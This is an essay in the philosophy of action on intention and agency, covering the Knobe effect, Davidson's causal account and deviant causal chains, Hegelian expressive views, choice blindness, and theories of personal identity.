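A proposed reform would make the intention to kill matter more. The Law Commission's *Law of homicide* (2026) provisionally proposes to reserve first-degree murder, with its mandatory life sentence, for people who intended to kill. Those who intended only serious injury would be guilty of second-degree murder, for which judges could choose a lesser sentence. The Commission set a deadline of 30 September 2026 for responses and expects to publish its final report in 2028.

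### The chairman and the environment

People outside the courts also seem to judge whether an action is intentional partly by what they think of it. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In one, a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment. In the other story, the programme helps the environment, and the chairman cares just as little about that.

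Of the people who read about the harm, 82 per cent said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23 per cent of those who read about the benefit said that he had helped it intentionally. Knobe then gave 42 people a story about a lieutenant who sends soldiers up a hill and cares only about capturing it. When the order moved the soldiers into the enemy's line of fire, 77 per cent said that the lieutenant had put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of the line of fire, 30 per cent said that he had done so intentionally.

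Other researchers have repeated the finding many times. In Many Labs 2 (2018), laboratories in many countries repeated 28 psychological experiments. They tested the chairman stories on nearly 8,000 people and found a difference at least as large as Knobe's. Alan Leslie, Knobe and Adam Cohen found a similar pattern in four- and five-year-olds, using a story about a boy who brings a frog to a girl's house and doesn't care whether it upsets or pleases her.

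Neither chairman aims at what happens to the environment, so Bratman's tests give the same result for both. If most people use "intentionally" correctly, the results count against what Bratman called the Simple View, which holds that doing something intentionally requires intending to do it. In several studies, people who said that an agent had caused harm intentionally tended to deny that causing it was his intention. Hugh McCann found this pattern himself but argued that the Simple View could still explain it.

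Philosophers had disagreed about such cases before anyone ran an experiment. Anscombe described a man whose job is to pump water into a house's cistern, and who keeps pumping although he knows the water is poisoned. Harman and Bratman hold that people sometimes do intentionally what they merely foresee, and this man seems a good example. Anscombe thought that if he was really just doing his usual job, he poisoned the household knowingly but not intentionally.

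### Why harm seems more intentional than help

Knobe's participants also rated how much blame or praise the agent deserved, from 0 to 6. Across both experiments, the average rating was 4.8 for blame when the agent did harm and 1.4 for praise when the agent helped. People who gave more blame or praise were also more likely to call the side effect intentional (r = 0.53). Knobe suggested that the difference between blame and praise may produce the difference in judgements about intentional action. The correlation alone can't establish this, since people might blame the chairman more because they already think he acted intentionally.

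*The Knobe Effect*, a review of the early debate, divides the explanations into those that appeal to our concept of intentional action and those that do not. Knobe came to hold that the concept itself is partly moral. With Dean Pettit, he proposed that we compare an agent's attitude with the one we expect of a decent person. We expect people to be against harming the environment and in favour of helping it, so a chairman who doesn't care either way seems, by comparison, to be in favour of harming it but not of helping it.

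The main alternative is that blame distorts how we use the word "intentionally". Fred Adams and Annie Steadman argued that people avoid saying the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally because they would seem to be excusing him. As Knobe noted in his reply, they accept his findings about how people talk and doubt only what these reveal about the concept. Others have suggested that anger at the chairman distorts the judgement itself. Liane Young and colleagues tested this on patients with damage to a brain area important for emotional responses, and the patients showed the same asymmetry. This counts against explaining the asymmetry by anger, but not against explaining it by blame, since we can blame people calmly.

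Machery (2008), in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, tried to produce the asymmetry without any wrongdoing. A thirsty man orders the largest drink in a shop. In one version he learns that it comes in a commemorative cup, and in the other that the price has gone up by a dollar. He doesn't care either way. Of the people asked, 95 per cent said that he paid the extra dollar intentionally, but only 45 per cent said that he got the cup intentionally. Machery concluded that we regard harmful side effects as costs that an agent accepts for the sake of a benefit, and paying a cost as intentional.

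However, the chairman does not think of the harm as a cost, since he doesn't care about the environment at all. The extra dollar is a means rather than a side effect, because Joe has to pay it to get his drink. It passes Bratman's test for an intended means, since if Joe finds that he is a dollar short, he has to look for another one.

Holton (2011), in *Norms and the Knobe effect*, explains the asymmetry by the agent's relation to a norm. An agent violates a norm intentionally if he knows he is violating it, but complies with a norm intentionally only if it guides him. The chairman who harms the environment knows he is violating a norm. The chairman who helps the environment does what a norm recommends, but the norm doesn't influence him, and he would have started the programme anyway.

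Another of Knobe's experiments favours this explanation. A businessman in Nazi Germany cares only about profit. He knows that reorganising his company will violate a racial law or, in the other version, comply with one. Most people said he violated the law intentionally, but few said he complied with it intentionally. Breaking that law was hardly wrong, so neither the badness of the result nor a wish to blame him can easily explain the difference. Knobe could reply that people react to the breach of a law before they consider whether the law was good, but that reply already implies that norms of every kind, not only moral ones, affect the judgement.

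Holton's explanation also allows us to call a side effect intentional even though the agent did not aim at it. If Jones's office has a rule about punctuality, he breaks it intentionally by going to the station, although being late is not part of his plan. If his union had told its members to arrive late that morning, he would be doing what the union wanted, but not intentionally.

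## Is an intention settled by what was in mind or by what was done?

Bratman's tests help us tell which outcomes Jones is pursuing, but they do not explain what makes it true that he is pursuing them. Suppose Jones wants to meet his aunt at the station and would also be glad to miss a dull morning at work. Each gives him a reason to walk there, but he may be going only to meet his aunt.

On the causal account, he is going in order to meet her if his desire to see her, and not his dislike of the office, makes him go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes causalism as possibly the most widely accepted theory of intentional action. Defenders of the expressive account look for the answer in the deed, and they usually start from the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel.

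### Having a reason and acting on it

When Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, many philosophers were convinced that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives him most of the credit for overturning that consensus. Davidson's paper became the first chapter of *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001).

For Davidson, a reason for acting combines a "pro attitude", such as a desire, with a belief that the action would serve it. For example, Jones wants to meet his aunt and believes that going to the station is a way to do so. Davidson's opponents could accept this, but they held that a reason explains an action by fitting it into a familiar pattern, and that looking for a cause was a mistake. In A. I. Melden's example, a driver raises his arm, and we see the point of the movement once we learn that he was signalling.

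Davidson replied that everything in the pattern can be present while the explanation is still wrong. The driver is approaching a turn, knows that he ought to signal and how to do it, and raises his arm. But he may have raised it to wave to a friend. In that case he had a reason to signal and made the right movement, but not for that reason. Similarly, a man who wants to lose weight and believes that exercise will help may exercise for a different reason. Davidson proposed that the word "because" adds a causal connection between the reason and the action.

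Davidson did not claim to have proved the causal account, but he argued that it alone promised to explain the connection between an action and the reason for it. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* replies that a causalist still has to explain why one of Jones's reasons moved him and the other did not, presumably by saying that the first was stronger. Davidson's opponents can also say that some reasons are stronger than others, and may then not need causes. But it is hard to see what makes a reason stronger, in the relevant sense, unless it does more to bring about the action.

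Another objection was that causes require laws, and there is no law that anyone who wants to see an aunt will walk to a station. Davidson answered that we can know that one event caused another without knowing any law that covers them, as when we see a stone break a window.

### The climber

Davidson also raised the best-known problem for his own view. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This thought so unnerves him that he loosens his hold. His desire and belief favour letting go and cause him to let go, but he does not do it intentionally.

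In an example from Daniel Bennett, the causal chain goes wrong at a later stage. A man shoots at someone he wants to kill and misses by a wide margin, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, points out that the gunman at least fired the gun on purpose, whereas the climber did nothing on purpose.

So the mental states have to cause the behaviour "in the right way", and philosophers have tried many times to say what that way is. For the gunman, we could require that the death come about as he planned. But events never match our plans exactly, and plans leave out most details. If Jones plans to meet his aunt under the clock and finds her at the bookstall, he still meets her intentionally. Requiring a plan doesn't solve the climber case either. As Keil notes, we can change the story so that the climber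 decides to let go at once, and this decision unnerves him.

Alvin Goldman thought philosophers could leave the matter to neurophysiologists. Keil doubts there is anything for them to find. He compares deviant causes with the side effects of a medicine, which differ from its main effect only in being unwanted. The climber's nerves and muscles could be working normally too. Alfred Mele imagined creatures whose motor systems shut down whenever something interferes with their normal guidance. Such a creature would never drop its companion out of nervousness, but Mele left open whether humans are built this way. *Is motor representation a potential answer to the problem of causal deviance?* argues that the brain's representations of movements do not solve the problem.

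The climber seems to have lost control, as *Causal Deviance in Brain–Computer Interfaces (BCIs)* (2025) says of such cases in general. In *Non-deviant Causation*, Joshua Shepherd suggests that an agent's behaviour has the right kind of cause if it comes about in the way that is normal for that agent, given the plan, across a suitable range of circumstances. This seems promising, because a climber who was letting go deliberately would open his hand further if the rope caught on his glove, whereas trembling fingers would not adjust. However, "normal" can't just mean "usual", because a nervous climber may usually tremble. *From causation to conscious control* (2023) also rejects Shepherd's related account of conscious control of action.

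Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, would abandon the causal account and start from control, using Harry Frankfurt's idea of guidance. Frankfurt described a driver who coasts downhill, satisfied with the car's speed and direction. The driver does nothing to change either, but he is guiding the car because he is ready to intervene. In *Agency and Alienation*, Jennifer Hornsby keeps causation but gives up on defining action by it. She proposes that someone raises her arm intentionally if it rises because she tries to raise it, and if in trying she exercises her capacity to raise it at will. The climber exercises no such capacity. Hornsby admits that her proposal is circular. *On deviant causal chains* argues that we need no general criterion of deviance.

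People may not draw a sharp line between intentional and unintentional actions. Quillien proposes in *Luck and Intentional Action* that we call an action intentional when the agent's desire for the outcome was a strong cause of it, and are less willing to do so when the outcome depended largely on chance. This would explain why we hesitate to say that a gunman killed his victim intentionally if his shot missed but stampeded a herd of wild pigs that trampled the victim to death.

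Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for a reason to cause an intentional action. He concluded that we cannot define intentional action by its causes, but he still believed that it has causes. These views are consistent. The climber shows that a suitable reason can cause behaviour without making it intentional, whereas Davidson's argument from the two reasons requires only that when someone acts on a reason, that reason is a cause of the action.

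### Purpose in the action itself

Charles Taylor (not the Taylor who criticised Rosenblueth) thought the problem began with how we distinguish actions from other events. *Hegel and the Philosophy of Action* (1983) contrasts two views. On the first, an action is an event with a special kind of cause, such as a desire or an intention. We could in principle identify the movement and its mental cause separately, and the same movement without that cause would not be an action. On the second, which Taylor found in Hegel, an action is by nature directed at something, and its purpose is part of it rather than a separate event that precedes it. This resembles Dewey's view that the child's looking at the candle and reaching for it are parts of a single activity.

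Taylor also concluded that if our purposes are in what we do, we may at first have only a dim sense of them, and come to understand them by putting them into words or carrying them out. Someone who takes intentions to be inner causes may instead think that we know them simply by looking inward.

Taylor's contrast does not by itself answer Davidson. We still have to explain why Jones's walk is directed at meeting his aunt and not at missing work. If he learned that she was coming on a later train, he would go to the office and set out again at noon. This is good evidence of his purpose, but a causalist will say that it is evidence of which desire is moving him. Taylor's view also does not imply that the result of an action determines its purpose. Jones's walk can be directed at meeting his aunt even if he never reaches the station.

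### Learning from the deed

In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), Hegel wrote that "the deed is the actual self". He was discussing the world of Greek tragedy, so he may not have meant it as a general definition. But elsewhere in the book he says that people learn what they are, and even what they were aiming at, only by acting. In another work he mocks the bad painter or poet who consoles himself with the high ideals in his head. He thinks we should judge such people by their works rather than their plans.

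In *Hegel's Practical Philosophy* (2008), the American philosopher Robert Pippin argues that Hegel's theory centres on how deeds reveal intentions. On his account, a person has only a provisional idea of what he intends before he acts. He learns what he was really committed to from the deed and from what other people can reasonably take it to be. Suppose a man sincerely promises to help a friend move house, then spends the day on errands that could have waited. On Pippin's reading, he may learn from this that he did not intend to help, whatever he told himself in the morning.

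In *Some Post-Davidsonian Elements of Hegel's Theory of Agency*, Robert Brandom (2011) starts from Davidson's idea that an event can have many descriptions. He reads Hegel as using "deed" for everything the agent brings about and "action" for the same event under the descriptions the agent had reason to make true. On this reading, there is no need for a separate inner event called an intention. The agent has authority over the intentional descriptions, while anyone who sees the results can describe the deed by its consequences.

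Brandom therefore thinks that every deed has an unforeseen side, whether or not it succeeds. Someone who opens a window has done what he set out to do, but he has also let out some warm air and perhaps seemed rude to his host. A handout for Brandom's lecture on the subject, also called *Some Post-Davidsonian Elements of Hegel's Theory of Agency*, contrasts two views. The first is that intention and deed match when an action succeeds and differ when it fails. The second, which Brandom attributes to Hegel, is that they are one and yet different in every action.

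The unity is the harder half to understand. On Brandom's account, we can look back on a finished deed and see it as the gradual working out of one intention, whose content was less definite at the start. The agent could not have described it so fully beforehand.

### Writing a book

This is easiest to see in an action that takes a long time. Suppose Jones's aunt spends three years writing a history of the county's railways. She begins with a list of stations and a rough plan. Her father, a signalman, appears in more and more chapters, until the book is as much a portrait of him as a history. The book offends her brother, and thieves use one of its maps to get into a disused tunnel.

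A causalist can say that many intentions produced the book, rather than a single mental event. The aunt's general intention leads her to form smaller ones, such as intentions to visit an archive or draft a chapter on the branch line, and each of these helps to cause a day's work. What she finds and writes gives her new beliefs and desires, so she changes the plan. In the third year, she forms a new intention to put her father at the centre of the book, which causes her to rewrite the opening.

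A defender of the expressive account will object that this makes writing sound like copying down finished thoughts. A writer often crosses out a sentence because it isn't what she meant, though she can't yet say what she did mean. When she finds a better sentence, she recognises it as right. Brandom says something similar about poets in his later book *A Spirit of Trust* (2019). Levine (2022), in *Brandom on Hegel and the Retrospective Determination of Intention*, takes Brandom to be denying that the poet's intention already contains the complete poem before he writes it.

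That is surely right, but the causalist can accept it. Husserl's thought of a blackbird left the bird's size open, and the aunt's intention can likewise leave open which words will fulfil it. John McDowell objected to Pippin on these grounds. A poet who writes a bad poem has intentionally put those words in that order, and in doing so has made his intention more specific, rather than discovering that he intended to write that poem all along. While the aunt is still looking for her sentence, she, like the diner with the menu, is undecided about what she wants, not ignorant of it.

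Sometimes, though, she does learn her aim from her deed, much as Pippin describes. Rereading her earliest drafts, she notices that she described the small stations where her father worked and left out several larger ones. She was already writing about him, although she would have denied it. But the finished book did not give her that aim. Her interest in her father explains which stations she chose only if it was already influencing her when she chose them, which is how reasons explain actions on the causal account.

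The writer also cannot assume that everything in her book expresses something in her. Levine discusses a poet who sets out to write a melancholy poem about loss and produces a bitter one. The poem may reveal a bitterness that the poet had not noticed. But nobody can fully predict how a plan, a poet's skill and the words will combine, so a poem can have meanings that the poet did not intend.

Long projects may depend on some misunderstanding from the start. In *Hegel's Philosophy of Action*, Yeomans describes seeing experienced do-it-yourselfers begin work with hopelessly optimistic estimates of time and cost, which they would never use afterwards to judge how well they had done. If the aunt had expected to finish her book in six months and taken longer, we would not say that she had failed to write the book she intended.

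### Where the deed and the intention differ

The causal account has little trouble with failed attempts. If the aunt has missed her train, Jones meets nobody, but his intention to meet her still caused his walk. On the expressive account, what he intended can't be the same as what he achieved, because he didn't intend to stand on an empty platform. Its defenders can reply that his deed includes more than its result. He asked the porter about the train and looked on the other platform, and these acts show whom he was trying to meet. This reply works as long as he has done enough to reveal his aim.

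Brandom also distinguishes an agent's "purpose", which is what he means to do, from his "intention", which covers everything the deed comes to include as it develops. An attempt fails in the ordinary sense if the deed does not achieve the purpose. But what Brandom calls a purpose is very close to what most people call an intention, so the surprising claim that an intention includes all of a deed's consequences results partly from giving the word a wider meaning.

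Accidents test whether the wider meaning is justified. Brandom supports that meaning with an argument about reference. At a party, someone says that the man in the corner drinking champagne is an economist, but the man he means is drinking ginger ale. A guest who knows this can report that the speaker called the man with the ginger ale an economist. Brandom thinks that others can redescribe our intentions in the same way. When I turn on the light and alert a burglar, the event I intend to bring about is in fact the alerting of a burglar.

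This report may be correct, but it does not follow that I intended to alert the burglar. Similarly, if Jones sets out to meet his aunt, who is the richest woman in the county, it does not follow that he aims to meet the richest woman in the county.

Levine also thinks that Brandom goes too far. He contrasts the burglar case with that of a person who intends to reach the far side of a river by the end of the day and discovers that he can only do it by swimming. Because the swim is a necessary means to his end, he can look back and see it as part of what he had committed himself to. Alerting a burglar, however, doesn't help me turn on the light. The thieves in the tunnel are the same kind of accident, and looking back can't make them part of what the aunt was trying to do.

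Deceit is a different sort of problem, because the deceiver's deed looks the same as a sincere one. Suppose a suitor carries the aunt's bags and listens patiently to her stories only because he hopes to inherit her money. Jones does the same things out of affection. The causal account distinguishes the two men by what moves them. A defender of the expressive account would tell us to keep watching, since the suitor will probably give himself away. But even if he dies before he does, he was still after her money. It is true that he would have left her if she had lost it, but this appeals to something he was disposed to do and never did.

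A person can also deceive himself about what he intends. In one of Levine's cases, someone thinks he is being kind to another person but is subtly mocking them. Others may notice this before he does, because they know his character and hear his tone. Levine concludes that the person was wrong about his intention from the start, rather than having a kind intention that the mockery made more definite. The expressive account is most persuasive here, and the case also shows that a deed can be the best evidence of what someone intended without being what made him intend it.

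Finally, some people intend to do things and never begin. Davidson's example was a man who intends to build a squirrel house but never takes a step towards it. The case was also a problem for Davidson's own view in 1963, when he denied that an intention is any kind of state and tried to explain intending in terms of acting with an intention. He concluded from it that intending is the basic notion, and that acting with an intention should be explained in terms of intending.

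Hegel was dismissive of such intentions, and compared the laurels of mere willing to dry leaves that were never green. In his 2011 paper, Brandom infers that where there is no deed, there is nothing intentional. According to Levine, Brandom's later view is that people do have intentions before they act, but that these lack determinacy. That describes the aunt's first idea for a book better than it describes many everyday plans. If Jones decides to catch the 9.15 and breaks his leg on the stairs, his intention was still definite. Bratman's work also suggests how an intention can make a difference before the deed, since Jones may already have turned down an invitation for that morning. One could count the refusal as a deed that expresses the intention, but if Jones broke his leg a moment after making up his mind, he would have had no time to refuse anything.

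### What an agent may disown

In the *Philosophy of Right* (1820), Hegel gives the agent a "right of knowledge", the right to accept responsibility only for what he knew about his deed and what was part of his purpose. Hegel's example is Oedipus, who killed a man without knowing it was his father. By modern standards, Oedipus is responsible for a killing but not for parricide. Hegel thought the heroes of Greek tragedy took responsibility for the whole deed because they had not yet learned to make this distinction.

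But the agent cannot disown everything he failed to think of. Hegel also held that a thinking person ought to know what kind of thing he is doing. In Levine's example, someone sets fire to a blue house and the fire spreads to the red house next door. He can't excuse himself by saying that he had only the blue house in mind, because he ought to have known that fire spreads. We can hold him responsible for burning the red house without saying that he was trying to burn it.

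Levine argues that Hegel always distinguished consequences of this kind from those that nobody could have foreseen, and that Brandom loses this distinction. Brandom wants to combine the modern view with the heroic one, so that a whole community shares responsibility for what each member does. Levine replies that this would explain why we are all responsible for the existence of burglars in our society, but would not make anyone responsible for alerting one by accident.

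Scholars also disagree about how far Hegel's theory is retrospective. Yeomans says that perhaps most of them think it makes the relation between agent and action essentially retrospective. In the most radical version, an intention comes into existence only after the deed and depends on how others react. Levine says Brandom does not accept this version. Yeomans objects that endorsing a deed afterwards can't be enough to make it mine, because I can also endorse what someone else has done, or the working of my own digestion. I must also have produced the deed in some suitable way. He finds several models of agency in Hegel, including a version of the belief-desire account.

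Yeomans's objection closely resembles Davidson's argument. Jones might later be pleased that he missed work, and his colleagues might be sure that this was why he went, but neither fact would make missing work his reason for going. Hegel's right of knowledge also counts against the more radical reading. An agent who could not know his purpose until after the deed would have no basis for saying which consequences he had known about and willed.

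### Explaining a choice one did not make

In 2005, psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues tested how well people know the reasons for what they have just done. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked the person to explain the choice. On three of the fifteen trials, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

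Participants noticed the switch at the time on only 13 per cent of these trials. The figure rose to 26 per cent when the researchers included those who later said or hinted that something had been wrong. The rest gave reasons for choosing a face they had not chosen. One man said that he liked earrings, though the woman he had picked was not wearing any. The researchers found no difference in detail, emotion or certainty between these explanations and the ones people gave for their real choices. They called the effect "choice blindness".

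Later studies extended the finding beyond faces. In 2010, Hall and his colleagues asked supermarket shoppers to choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly swapped the samples before the shoppers tasted their choice again. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. In a survey of moral opinions published in 2012, the researchers reversed the meaning of some statements after people had answered. Sixty-nine per cent of the participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued for the opposite of what they had said.

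These people were wrong about their reasons, but they may still have had some, because the switch came after the choice and could not have removed whatever had led them to choose. The man who mentioned earrings cannot have been attracted by them, since the woman he chose wasn't wearing any. He may have preferred her smile, and either forgotten that or never known it. Some choices between similar faces may have been close to arbitrary, but the experiment does not show that they all were. It is also weaker evidence about cases like Jones's walk, since someone who has planned a meeting for a week has many more opportunities to notice why he is going.

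The results count against the idea that people know their own reasons just by looking inward. Pippin would welcome this, and so could Davidson, whose argument depends on the difference between a reason that would justify an action and the reason that produced it. But the results also show a danger in learning one's intentions from the deed, since the participants looked at what they took to be the outcome of their choice and found a reason that suited it. A defender of the expressive account can answer that the participants were mistaken about the deed, because they had pointed to the other photograph. Yet even the experimenters did not know, from seeing them point to it, why they had preferred it.

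An explanation of this kind may still affect what a person does next. In a 2014 study, Johansson and his colleagues had people choose again from the same pairs of faces. After a switch, people became more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected.

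## Is an agent's identity made by what it does?

If what people think they have done can influence their later choices, as it did with the switched photographs, such effects may add up over a lifetime. Some philosophers go further and hold that an agent's identity consists in what it does.

An agent's "identity" can mean several things here. It can mean what makes Jones an agent at all, unlike the station clock. It can mean what makes the man on the platform the same agent as the man who left home to meet his aunt, which philosophers call the question of persistence. It can also mean his character, such as whether he is a kind nephew or an unreliable employee. A coward who becomes brave is still the same agent, although his character has changed. The claim that deeds make an agent's identity might therefore be true in one of these senses and false in another.

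### Lightning and its flash

Friedrich Nietzsche denied that there is any doer behind the deed. In *On the Genealogy of Morals* (1887), he compared believers in such a doer with people who separate lightning from its flash, as if the lightning existed first and then flashed. He thought grammar encourages this mistake because our verbs need subjects, so when we say that a strong man uses his strength, we imagine a neutral self that could have left it unused.

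Nietzsche thought people also have a motive for believing that an agent is separate from its deeds. In his example, lambs can blame birds of prey for eating them only if the birds were free to behave like lambs. The same belief lets the lambs take credit for being harmless, as if they had chosen it.

The argument from grammar shows that a grammatical subject does not guarantee a doer in the world, but it doesn't show that there is none. Unlike lightning, which exists only while it flashes, Jones still exists when he is asleep. Nietzsche could reply that he denied only the neutral chooser, not the living body with its drives. Later in the same book, he describes human beings as animals that have learned to promise. Someone who can promise treats an earlier "I will" as binding and vouches for his own future, which is hard to understand if there are only separate deeds.

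Sharkey (2016), in *Grounding and Generating the Ethical*, finds a less extreme view in Nietzsche and compares it with Hegel's view of the deed. On this reading, behaviour expresses an underlying will, so what people do indicates what they are. The self is a structure of drives, and an action can express it badly, as when someone merely does what an institution requires. This reading makes better sense of the passage about promising. But if an action can misrepresent a person's drives, the person is more than the action, and what remains of Nietzsche's claim is mainly about character.

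### Making oneself an agent

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard gives deeds a different role. Korsgaard (2009), in *Self-Constitution*, argues that by acting, people make themselves into unified agents. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A movement is my action only if I produce it, and not merely some force working in me.
2. There must therefore be a difference between me and the various impulses I have.
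3. I establish this difference by choosing on a principle, which I am prepared to follow on other occasions too.
4. So it is in choosing and acting that I become one agent, instead of a collection of impulses.

Korsgaard, following Plato, compares a person with a city. A Spartan can attack an Athenian without Sparta going to war with Athens. Sparta goes to war only if the decision is made through its constitution. Similarly, she holds that an action comes from a person's constitution, and therefore from the person as a whole. Berdini classes this as an authorship view of agency, because it explains how someone's mind must be organised for an action to be her own.

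Suppose Jones feels drawn both to the station and to the office. If the stronger pull determines where he goes, on Korsgaard's view he has not decided anything. To act, he has to treat something as a reason, perhaps that his aunt is relying on him. If he would drop this reason as soon as he had another impulse, there would be little difference between Jones and the succession of his impulses.

Korsgaard's account seems too demanding, since people often act on a whim. If Jones buys a bar of chocolate because he suddenly fancies one, he has still acted. Korsgaard can answer that unity comes in degrees, and that a badly unified action is still an action, as a house with a leaking roof is still a house. She also allows that other animals act, guided by instincts as we are by principles. These concessions are sensible, but they mean that a creature can be an agent without having deliberated about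 anything.

The idea that agents make themselves also seems circular. Nobody can make anything unless he already exists, so Jones must exist before he can make himself an agent.

Korsgaard calls this the paradox of self-constitution, and replies that living things do something similar. A giraffe eats leaves, its body turns them into more giraffe, and this enables it to reach for more leaves. Being a giraffe consists in carrying on this activity, so we don't object that it must already be a giraffe to keep making itself into one. In the same way, she thinks, being a person consists in continually making oneself into one, and there is no finished agent separate from that activity.

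The reply removes the apparent contradiction, but it explains how an agent maintains itself better than it explains how an agent begins. The giraffe keeps itself alive by eating leaves, but it came from parents and was born with a working stomach. A child likewise begins with needs and abilities she did not choose, and other people teach her the first principles she acts on. Later she can revise those principles, but only by relying on other things she already cares about. So action can maintain and reorganise an agent if something capable of simpler action already exists.

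### How large is a self?

In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), the biologist Michael Levin proposes defining the limits of a self by how far the goals it can pursue extend in space and time. A bacterium might respond to the sugar around it over a few minutes. A dog can pursue goals over a larger area and a longer period, and a person can work for a result on another continent or after her own death.

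Levin developed the proposal partly to explain how many cells can form one self. When a salamander loses a leg, its cells rebuild the leg and stop when it is complete. No single cell has a leg as its goal, but the cells exchange chemical and electrical signals and together produce a result on a much larger scale. Levin suggests that in some cancers, cells lose this contact with their neighbours, return to the smaller goals of single-celled creatures, and treat the rest of the body as their surroundings. His laboratory has reported that changing the voltage across cell membranes in tadpoles can reduce the number of tumours that cancer-causing genes produce.

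Levin's proposal is about what counts as one agent and where that agent ends. It explains little about character, since an honest person and a swindler can have goals on the same scale. Goals alone also can't separate one agent from another, because Jones and his aunt can both aim to meet under the station clock and still be two people. To count them as two agents, Levin also needs to consider how closely the parts of a system exchange information and control one another.

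Biologists may also disagree about what the cells' "goals" are. A process can return to the same end state after a disturbance without anything expecting or wanting it to, as happens with the water in our blood. The electrical experiments support the claim that communication between cells affects how they grow, but they do not show that tissue pursues a leg in the sense that Jones pursues a meeting.

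### People who cannot move

Levin's boundary depends on what a self *can* pursue rather than what it does, and this difference matters when an illness takes away someone's power to move. After a stroke, the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby could control little more than his left eyelid. He dictated a memoir, published in 1997, by blinking as an assistant recited the alphabet. If his eyelid had failed too, he could still have composed sentences in his head, though nobody would have known.

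In 2006, Adrian Owen and his colleagues reported on a woman who showed no outward sign of awareness after a road accident. When they asked her to imagine playing tennis or walking through her house, her brain scans showed patterns like those of healthy volunteers following the same instructions. In a 2010 study of 54 patients with severe disorders of consciousness, five could produce such patterns on request.

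If we judge agents by what they visibly do, the woman was no longer an agent. Someone who thinks deeds identify agents can reply that imagining a tennis match when asked to is itself a deed. That seems right, but it means giving up the idea that an agent's visible actions determine what it is, and it leaves the view much less opposed to appeals to inner states.

Galen Strawson has described imaginary creatures, the Weather Watchers, who are rooted to the ground. They have thoughts and feelings about the weather, including hopes for sunshine, but they cannot do anything about it and have no disposition to try. If such creatures are possible, they have minds and expectations without being agents. Being an agent therefore seems to require the ability to do something on purpose, if only in thought. It doesn't require having done so already, and the requirement doesn't extend to everything with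 a mind.

### Consistency over a lifetime

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce applied the idea to a person's whole life, writing in *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868) that a man's identity "consists in the consistency of what he does and thinks".

Peirce held that every thought is a sign, whose meaning depends on later thoughts that interpret it. Since a life is a train of thoughts, he concluded that a person is a sign too. He argued that a person comes to mean more by learning, just as the word "electricity" meant more in his day than in Benjamin Franklin's because people had learned more about it. Peirce thought we resist the comparison because we identify ourselves with the will and its power over the body, whereas he regarded the body as only an instrument of thought.

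The comparison helps explain how someone can change a great deal and remain the same person. Jones's opinions at sixty may develop those he had at twenty, even if he no longer agrees with them. Since Peirce includes what a man thinks, his view also covers Bauby's unspoken sentences.

Consistent behavior is not enough to identify one person, because someone may have more in common with a like-minded colleague than with himself at twenty. Peirce might not have seen this as a problem, since he believed that an individual, considered apart from other people, is "only a negation". But his view does not help us decide whether a man we meet today is the same person we knew years ago.

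Two agents with the same record raise a similar problem. A clerk in Leeds and a clerk in Hull might live lives that match act for act. Any description of what one has done would fit the other equally well, yet they would be two people. We could tell their deeds apart by where they happened, but to group the deeds into lives, we would already have to know which ones were done by the same clerk, which is what we were trying to work out from the deeds.

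### Memory, character and intention

The main rival view begins with John Locke, who held that a person persists as far as his consciousness reaches back to his past actions and thoughts. Locke imagined a prince's soul entering a cobbler's body and bringing the consciousness of the prince's past life. He thought the result would be the same person as the prince, accountable only for the prince's actions. On this view, consciousness determines both who a person is and which deeds are his.

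Thomas Reid objected to Locke's memory test of identity because people forget things. An old general may remember capturing an enemy flag as a young officer, and the officer may have remembered being flogged as a boy, although the general has forgotten it. By Locke's test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit repaired the view with chains of overlapping connections. These include memories, lasting beliefs and desires, character traits, and the connection between an intention and the later act that carries it out. Two people at different times are strongly connected if they have at least half as many direct connections as hold, over every day, in the life of nearly every actual person. The general and the boy may have few direct connections, but a chain of strong ones joins them through the officer.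 Parfit also required that the connections have the right kind of cause and that the chain not branch to two people at once.

Jones decided that morning to go for a walk and then went, so his decision and his walk form one of Parfit's psychological connections. On this account, deeds contribute to a person's persistence together with the states of mind that lead to them.

### Who should expect the pain?

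In "The Self and the Future" (1970), Bernard Williams tested such views by asking what a person could reasonably expect to suffer. He told what seems to be the same story in two ways.

In the first version, a machine exchanges the memories and characters of two people, A and B. Beforehand, the experimenter says that he will torture one of the resulting people and give the other $100,000, and he asks A to choose, on purely selfish grounds, who gets which. It seems that A should want the money to go to the person with B's body, since that person will remember A's life and say that A chose well. This suggests that people can swap bodies.

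In the second version, a man tells A that he will torture him tomorrow. A is afraid. The man then explains what he will do before the torture begins:

1. He will erase all of A's memories.
2. He will also change A's character.
3. He will give A false memories of an invented life.
4. These memories and traits will instead match those of a real person, B.
5. He will copy them from B's brain, which he will leave as it was.
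6. He will also put A's memories and character into B.

The first step should not reassure A, because he can dread pain that he will suffer while confused about who he is. Each later step seems only to make things worse for him. Yet the sixth step brings us back to the first version, in which A was supposed to have moved into B's body. It is hard to see how something the man does to B could give A a reason to stop being afraid.

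Williams suggested that until someone shows what is wrong with A's fear, A should perhaps choose to have the torture inflicted on B's body, though he admitted that this would be a risk. The two versions show that our sense of what we can expect does not clearly favour psychological continuity over bodily continuity. A's past deeds do not help to decide between the two, because one of the people who leave the machine remembers doing those deeds and the other has the body that did them.

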